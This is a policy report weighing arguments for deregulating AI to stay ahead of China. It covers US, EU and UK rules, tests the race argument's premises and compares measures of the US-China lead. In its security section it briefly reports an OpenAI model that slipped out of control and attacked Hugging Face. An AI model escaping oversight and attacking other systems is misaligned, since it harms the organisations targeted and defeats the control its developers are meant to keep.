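# Should the West Loosen AI Rules to Stay Ahead of China? The Arguments for Deregulation, Isolation and Engagement

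## The dispute, its terms and the rules already loosened

Western politicians and companies disagree about whether strict rules on artificial intelligence would let China overtake the United States, and about how far Western governments should deal with China over the technology's risks. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to slow down until safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

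That exchange mixed two questions. The domestic question is how strictly a government should regulate the companies that build and use AI. The foreign question is whether it should isolate China or engage with it. Isolation here means denying China access to chips, models, research ties and rule-making. Engagement means dealing with China on AI risks through talks, incident channels, shared standards or verified commitments. An answer to the first question does not settle the second, and people hold every combination of answers.

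In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for fewer rules at home and tighter enforcement of the limits on chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, also wants few rules and has dismissed AI risks as overblown, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But he has argued for years that American companies should sell to China. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to cut American AI research and trade ties with China. That year he also introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit advanced models to federal testing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, called for international rules and a mutual slowdown with China.

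| | Isolate China | Engage China |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose rules at home** | The White House's AI Action Plan | Jensen Huang |
| **Strict rules at home** | Josh Hawley | Jacob Coxon |

Some of the main figures fit more than one position in this table. Trump's administration wrote the plan in the top left corner, but his Treasury secretary was preparing for talks with China's vice-premier the same week Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that Altman and Huang would both attend the state dinner for President Xi Jinping that followed. Amodei wants outside scrutiny of AI companies and negotiations with "authoritarian powers", in Garekar's account, and he has also been one of the loudest supporters of keeping advanced chips from China. At least in principle, a government can isolate China on hardware while engaging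 it on safety.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. Legislators like to set thresholds by compute because they can count it. California's law on frontier models covers those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10^25, a tenth of that. Compute is also what governments can most easily stop at a border, through export controls, which are the limits that the United States and its allies place on selling China advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

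AI abilities cross borders more easily than chips do. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone in any country can download, run and modify it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. A rival can attempt this even when the stronger model's parameters are secret. Both matter to any estimate of the lead, the distance between the best American and the best Chinese AI. People measure that distance in capability, months, compute or adoption, and a country can be well ahead on one of these and level on another.

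The distinction most often lost in this dispute is between developer rules and use rules. Developer rules are legal duties on the companies that build frontier models, such as testing, disclosure and incident reporting, and they bind perhaps a dozen firms. Use rules apply to organisations that use AI, for example in hiring, schools or hospitals, and can reach many thousands. If rules slow the building of better models, developer rules are the more likely cause. Use rules have more effect on how quickly a country puts AI to work. A politician who attacks "AI regulation" may mean either kind, and several of the measures below that politicians defended as a way to win a technological race removed or delayed use rules.

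Preemption is when a federal law or measure overrides state laws on the same subject. In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others might, and all of them end up worse off. Pacing, which Amodei proposed, means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", so readers will also see those terms in American government documents.

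### Federal orders and the attempts to override the states

The federal government had few AI rules to loosen. Congress had passed no rules for AI developers, and the closest equivalent was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

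Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two 2024 memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and his staff 180 days to produce an action plan. The order does not mention China. Its stated aims are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and its stated complaints are "ideological bias" and barriers to innovation.

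With Biden's order gone, Republicans in Congress turned to the AI rules that remained, which were the states'. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Laws that treat AI like anything else, such as ordinary fraud statutes, would have survived. The Institute for Law & AI judged in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that the provision would have all but eliminated state regulation aimed at AI "and replaced it with nothing". The moratorium's backers in the Senate rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

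China was a large part of the public case for the moratorium. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, recalls that the administration argued "at every turn" that even basic transparency rules would surrender the American lead to China. Trahan opposed the moratorium, but Trump's own remarks in September 2026 support her account.

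The Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025. It changed no law by itself. The White House recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, review investigations begun under Biden that might burden AI companies. Garekar describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. That is fair to most of it, but the White House also proposed that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into how models work and how to control them. The plan does name China, chiefly in the chapter on international policy, where the White House proposed stronger enforcement of export controls and a campaign against Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

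Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language, this time for the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. That attempt failed too, and on 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead.

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), left every state law on the books, because a president cannot repeal state legislation. Only Congress or the courts can displace it. What Trump could do was make such laws expensive to keep, and he did so by several routes:

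- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they regulate commerce beyond the state's borders.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, the same lever that the Senate had rejected in July.
- Other agencies had to consider making their grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
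- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress and told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

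In the order, Trump writes of "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. But he does not name China, and his three specific complaints against state laws have little to do with any foreign country: fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states force ideological bias into models; and some states regulate beyond their borders. The race adds urgency, but American businesses make the same complaints about state regulation in many other fields.

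### The state laws that remain

The only state law Trump singled out in the order was Colorado's, which is mainly a use rule. The Colorado AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate unlawfully when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. Some duties fall on the firms that build such systems, but these depend on how a system is used, not on its size or power. Colorado's legislators had doubts themselves and delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. In the meantime xAI sued to overturn it, and the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had intervened in the case, the kind of action Trump's order had called for.

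California and New York chose rules for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to get permission to build or release a model.

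New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has gone further, with a law that Trahan describes as the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. State rules for developers thus grew stricter during the two years in which the federal government was trying to remove them. The largest companies face more legal requirements in the US at the end of 2026 than they did at the start of 2025, when Biden's reporting duty was the only one.

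### The 2026 order on testing, and a ban without a statute

By the spring of 2026 the White House was itself worried about models that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, deals mostly with defending government networks, but one section concerns the release of new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Another clause bars reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

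The length of that window was negotiated. A May draft, which the White House rejected, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under a voluntary scheme a major developer can decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the problems. The order also provided no new money and left the definition of a covered model to be written later. It does not name China either, although Trump refers to "adversaries" who steal American intellectual property.

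The same month showed that a government with few AI rules can still intervene forcefully. The administration barred access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export control law because no AI safety statute existed. The law was an odd fit, since lawmakers wrote export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the government applied them to an American company's product over a flaw in its safeguards. Anthropic arguably faced no less regulation in those weeks than it would have under a testing statute with published criteria, and the regulation was probably no more predictable. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such interventions affect companies' willingness to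 cooperate with the voluntary scheme.

### Congress after the midterms

LawAI concluded from the moratorium's defeat that any new attempt at preemption would have to include some federal rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan circulated a draft bill that combined the two. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, compared with ten under the moratorium, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the bill and a safety group's objection that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

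In July Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill aimed at frontier developers, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Obernolte said it would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was using the argument usually made for loosening rules to support new ones.

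Democrats won control of both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, by margins that few had predicted. Trahan reads the result as a mandate for rules on AI. She cites exit polls and more than 40 local ballot measures on data centres, all but one of which went in favour of limits. Hashim (2026), who also favours regulation, is more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He thinks AI did not decide how people voted, outside certain local races, but that the result will still have a large effect on AI. Trahan is now revising the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest companies, to make developers report near misses, and to let the government order fixes or pause a model when a developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. The power to pause a model is close to one that Trump's June order expressly disclaimed.

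If Trump vetoes any of these bills, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim put the Democrats' best case at 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would still need around 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. The Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) calls the odds "steep" for these reasons, but it also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that must pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption, and a serious accident could change Republican votes. Meanwhile,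 states are still passing their own laws, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that patchwork to outlast the midterms even if a federal standard arrives.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union had far more rules to loosen. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and contains both kinds of rule. It has banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models carry systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The longest part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams, judges creditworthiness or runs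 inside a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, write technical documentation and provide for human oversight, and the organisations that use these systems also have duties.

The EU postponed this last part. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review report from that month, gives the new dates. For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban apps that create fake nude images of real people,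 starting in December 2026. Europe's largest loosening concerned rules that depend on how AI is used. The developer rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, so a company training a frontier model has roughly the same duties there as before.

The Commission's reasons for loosening the rules were partly practical: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. It also cited general competitiveness and the cost of paperwork, especially for small firms. China was not the main reason. The competitiveness argument owed much to a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind both the United States and China in advanced technology, though much of his evidence on the digital sector compares Europe with America.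 Pressure to loosen the rules also came from the United States. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. On the same day, the Commission dropped its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI from its work programme, saying that the member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on one.

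Britain had few AI-specific rules to loosen. Each regulator applies existing law to AI in its own field, and the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to add binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration. That same month they renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models with the companies' consent, the AI Security Institute. In October they proposed "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out products with some regulations temporarily relaxed. Ministers justified the labs on the grounds of economic growth and better public services.

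## The argument for loosening the rules, premise by premise

European and British ministers loosened their rules mostly to promote growth and reduce paperwork. The argument that strict rules would let China win is mainly American. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, is one of its best-known advocates. In June 2026 he estimated that the US led China by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

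Elected politicians make the case with fewer numbers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In his Paris speech against excessive regulation, Vance also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, quotes both men in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He opposes the argument but lays it out more fully than most of its supporters do.

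OpenAI and Google made their version of the argument in March 2025, in comments the White House had requested on its coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state laws could burden American companies and undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks, often ignoring the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and competitiveness.

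Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the least willing to accept delay. In an essay of 10 August 2026, he wrote that any policy that slowed American model releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) connects this to his view that technological leads can be a matter of weeks. But he does not want to isolate China. In late July he told the *Financial Times* that banning Chinese models was "not an effective solution", according to Constantin's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026).

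Superville and Tang reported on 13 September 2026 that Trump thinks winning would itself help deal with AI's risks. A day later, The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he had called such attempts part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the only guardrail AI needed. Yet on the 13th he had also accepted that some regulation was necessary, without giving details. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" too, provided the United States kept its edge over China.

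### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. It matters greatly which country leads in AI.
2. The West leads China, but narrowly.
3. The West can make its lead last long enough to be worth having.
4. Rules slow the development of AI enough to matter.
5. China will not slow down in turn if the West does.
6. Being first brings more security than light rules cost.

The conclusion is that Western governments should drop safety rules that slow their developers down, at least until the lead is secure.

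Most people in the dispute accept that it matters who leads, but they disagree about what leading means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under Biden came to fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was close, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Sacks uses a commercial standard, under which winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If Biden's officials were right, a lead of a few months at the frontier could be decisive, but if Sacks is right, price and availability matter at least as much, and a safety test that delays a new model by some weeks would probably do little harm.

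Even Sacks and Zuckerberg seem to differ on the size of the lead, but the argument depends on it being narrow. If it were wide, the United States could delay somewhat without losing it. Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, judged in 2023 that the lead was large enough for the country to set up guardrails even if they held back innovation. But a narrow lead also suggests that rivals catch up quickly, in which case it is hard to see how the West could keep any lead for long. So the argument requires a lead that the West could lose through a short delay but could otherwise hold for years.

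Both can be true if advantages compound, so that a country slightly ahead at some critical point, such as when AI can do most AI research, pulls away for good. Abiri attributes a claim of this kind to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He also lists more ordinary reasons why a lead might last. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from China, and customers who have built a model into their products find it expensive to switch. None of these depends much on loose safety rules. Export controls themselves restrict American companies, and Nvidia calls them "misguided".

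The fourth premise is that rules slow development. Compliance takes money and staff that could go into research, reviews delay releases, and strict rules may drive researchers and investors abroad. How much the slowing matters depends on how it happens. Suppose the United States leads by six months. If a rule makes every developer wait a month before each release, but work on the next model continues in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If a rule slows research itself by a tenth, the lead shrinks by a month every ten months and is gone after five years. That assumes China keeps its pace. Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay to releases concerns the first case, in which the loss does not grow.

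Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in an interview that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, Sacks complained that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". These remarks combine two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that China does not restrain its developers now, although it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The second is that China would not agree to slow down if the United States proposed it. Dario Amodei seemed to accept the second claim in 2023, when he told senators that a pause would hand power to adversaries who did not share American values, but three years later he was calling for a slowdown himself.

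The last premise, about security, turns a commercial argument into a patriotic one. It draws on an old idea in the study of war that a country with overwhelming power need not fight, because no weaker country would be foolish enough to attack it. A leading country could also set rules for everyone else later, a plan Abiri paraphrases as "win first, tidy up later".

A more practical version of the argument is that caution weakens defenders. In 2026, an OpenAI model that had slipped out of control attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and code. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models limited cybersecurity work, according to 观察者网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Advocates of light rules can cite those limits, though critics can respond that the attack happened because a company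 had lost control of its own model.

### Where the argument can fail

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He grants for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping oversight would deliver the security that the advocates promise. He says this depends on three assumptions, which he calls durable lead, low drag and net security benefit. They correspond to premises 3, 4 and 6 above.

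The name "low drag" is confusing because Abiri uses it for the belief that rules impose a lot of drag, enough that removing them would noticeably speed up development. Someone who thinks safety rules slow development very little therefore rejects the low drag assumption.

The case for dropping the rules fails if any one of these three is false. Suppose first that the lead cannot last. The West would then gain a few months, after which China would have the same capabilities and the West would still have its loose rules. Abiri allows that loosening the rules might still be rational if a country could do something decisive with a year's superiority, such as securing its critical infrastructure or making a breakthrough in defence. Premise 3 above therefore requires only a lead that lasts long enough to be worth having.

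If the lead can last but rules hardly slow developers down, removing the rules would expose the West to more risk for almost no extra speed. Even if the lead can last and rules do slow developers, loosening them could keep the West ahead, as advocates intend, and still leave it less safe, because being first might add less security than the looser rules take away.

The other three premises matter too. If it made no difference who led, there would be no reason to hurry, and if China were willing to slow down, both countries could do so together. But accepting all three does not settle which policy to choose. A politician who believes that the West's lead is vital and narrow, and that China will not slow down, could equally call for tighter export controls, better protection of American models against theft, or public money for chip factories. Biden's officials mostly shared those beliefs,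 and they restricted chip sales to China while making developers report their safety tests.

Someone can also find each premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all of them to hold at once. If the durable lead, low drag and net security benefit assumptions each have a 70 per cent chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 34 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a lead that lasts for years would bring more security than one that lasts for months, so the combined chance could be higher.

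Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false, but he also states the doctrine in an extreme form, in which every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Few advocates would agree with that. Altman, for example, told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Sacks comes closer to the extreme position. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, he describes the alarm about AI as "becoming a panic". When Amodei and other company heads asked for regulation that month, he replied that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 also came close to the extreme position in practice.

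### Weaker conclusions, which need less

Much of what politicians and companies ask for is more modest than ending safety rules, and they can defend it without most of the six premises.

In 2025, Google called for one federal standard instead of fifty state ones. The case for this rests only on the premise that complying with many different laws costs more than complying with one, which has no bearing on how strict the one law should be. A federal law could require audits and incident reports, as the FRONTIER Act would, and still save companies from having to follow different rules in each state. The dispute over preempting state laws is therefore largely about whether Congress would also pass a real federal standard, and has little to do with China.

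The same goes for exempting small firms from use rules. Some compliance costs are the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand, so they are a heavier burden on the small one. A ten-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications is not going to cause a catastrophe. Its software could discriminate against applicants, which is a reason to keep some rules, but that has little to do with who builds the best frontier model. Navigating AI Risks, which favours regulation, accepts a version of this point for developers, warning that uniform rules for small and very large models could burden harmless ones and stifle innovation.

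Faster permits for data centres have even less to do with AI safety. Zuckerberg says the United States leads in chip design but is falling behind China in energy and data centres, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so slow construction is a serious cost to the company. In a March 2025 submission, Anthropic also warned that failing to meet AI's energy needs put American technological leadership at risk, and it asked the government to build up its capacity to test powerful models. These two goals are compatible. The burden of faster permits would fall mostly on people who live near the sites and worry about their water, farmland and electricity bills.

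Zuckerberg also argues that American laboratories must respect more limits on training data than foreign ones. He says the United States should ease those limits and reconsider its policies on distillation if it wants its open-weight models to lead. OpenAI likewise cited China when it asked for looser copyright restrictions on training data. These limits may well slow developers, but the dispute over them is between developers and authors, publishers and rival companies. A government could settle it in the developers' favour without changing any safety tests.

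Each of these proposals might be right, but evidence for a weaker conclusion doesn't establish the strong one. A two-year wait for a grid connection could well make the United States lose part of its lead, but that isn't evidence that a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents would do the same.

### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics have long suspected that American companies talk about China because it helps them to avoid regulation. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, traced the argument through disputes that had little to do with frontier models. In 2018 a press photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook. He also warned at the time that requiring consent for facial recognition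 could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that new antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar case in a letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

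Transformer extends this history to frontier AI, drawing on a forthcoming paper by AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and the group's head argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back industry-friendly candidates. OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal.

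Some of the officials who received these arguments came from the same circles as the people making them. Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Reviewers also saw commercial interests behind Zuckerberg's August essay. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* said the future he described is mainly good for Meta. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's computing.

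Meta would profit from light rules whether or not a month's delay would endanger the American lead, so its motive does not refute the argument, which has to be judged by examining the lead and the delay. Transformer concedes that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. The critics have interests and backers too. The article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, which has its own views on regulation and China. A reader who dismissed every argument that had money behind it would have to dismiss this critique as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a more serious, factual charge that the story of a race for decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the rivalry it describes. Whether he is right depends on what China is actually trying to build.

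Companies with opposite interests also invoke the race with China. Nvidia and Anthropic both appeal to American leadership, Nvidia to argue for selling chips to China and Anthropic to argue against it, and they cannot both be right. Mentioning China apparently makes almost any request more persuasive in Washington.

The lobbying record does give a reason to discount unsupported numbers from people with a stake in the outcome, including Sacks's six to nine months and Zuckerberg's single month. It is also relevant to premise 4, the claim that rules slow development enough to matter. Over eight years, companies and their allies have warned in nearly the same words that China would benefit from antitrust law, privacy law, consent for facial recognition, safety testing and state AI laws in general. These measures would cost very different amounts, and some might cost frontier developers almost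 nothing, so a legislator cannot use the warnings to tell which are expensive.

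## What a lead over China is, how large it is and how long it lasts

In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Two months later Zuckerberg argued as if leads were measured in weeks. Each could have cited credible measurements, because people measure at least four different things and call all of them "the lead".

A capability lead is the difference in test scores between the best American and the best Chinese model. A time lead is the number of months the trailing country needs to match a given model. A compute lead is the ratio of the two countries' usable computing power. A country has an adoption lead if it uses AI more than the other does in its companies, public services and armed forces.

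In October 2026 the United States led on capability while China, by one count, led on adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the capability index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. The most used model that month on OpenRouter, a platform where developers rent models from many companies, was China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more dramatic version, in which America has the smarter model but uses it mainly to answer questions in a data centre, while China uses a slightly worse one to help run schools, optimise factories and pilot drones.

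### Scores

The best-known figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model's margin over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, and Abiri relies on that fall for his claim that leads do not last. The margin then stopped shrinking. Models from the two countries swapped places at the top several times, and in March 2026 the top American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity.

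Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found that the gap fell later and more steeply. By their measure, it averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year to mid-2026, then dropped to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). They put it at around 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

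Small percentages like these can hide large differences, because many tests have become too easy. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On PortBench, an unpublished test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The average gap across many easy tests and a few hard ones will be small even if one model is much better at hard work.

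Another weakness of published tests is that developers can train for them, deliberately or not. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the company Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a new one, 60 per cent of which uses private test sets or withheld answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi dropped to 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. The new index also changed the mix of subjects, adding more scientific work, so secrecy may not account for all of the difference.

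American companies have released better models since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor but still ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap on the new index has therefore probably grown, although EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it at 11 to 12 points on 4 December.

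### Months

CAISI turns scores into months using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. Tasks that every model solves have little effect on the estimated differences between models, so the method avoids much of the problem with easy tests. CAISI's estimates imply that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

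The last step is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

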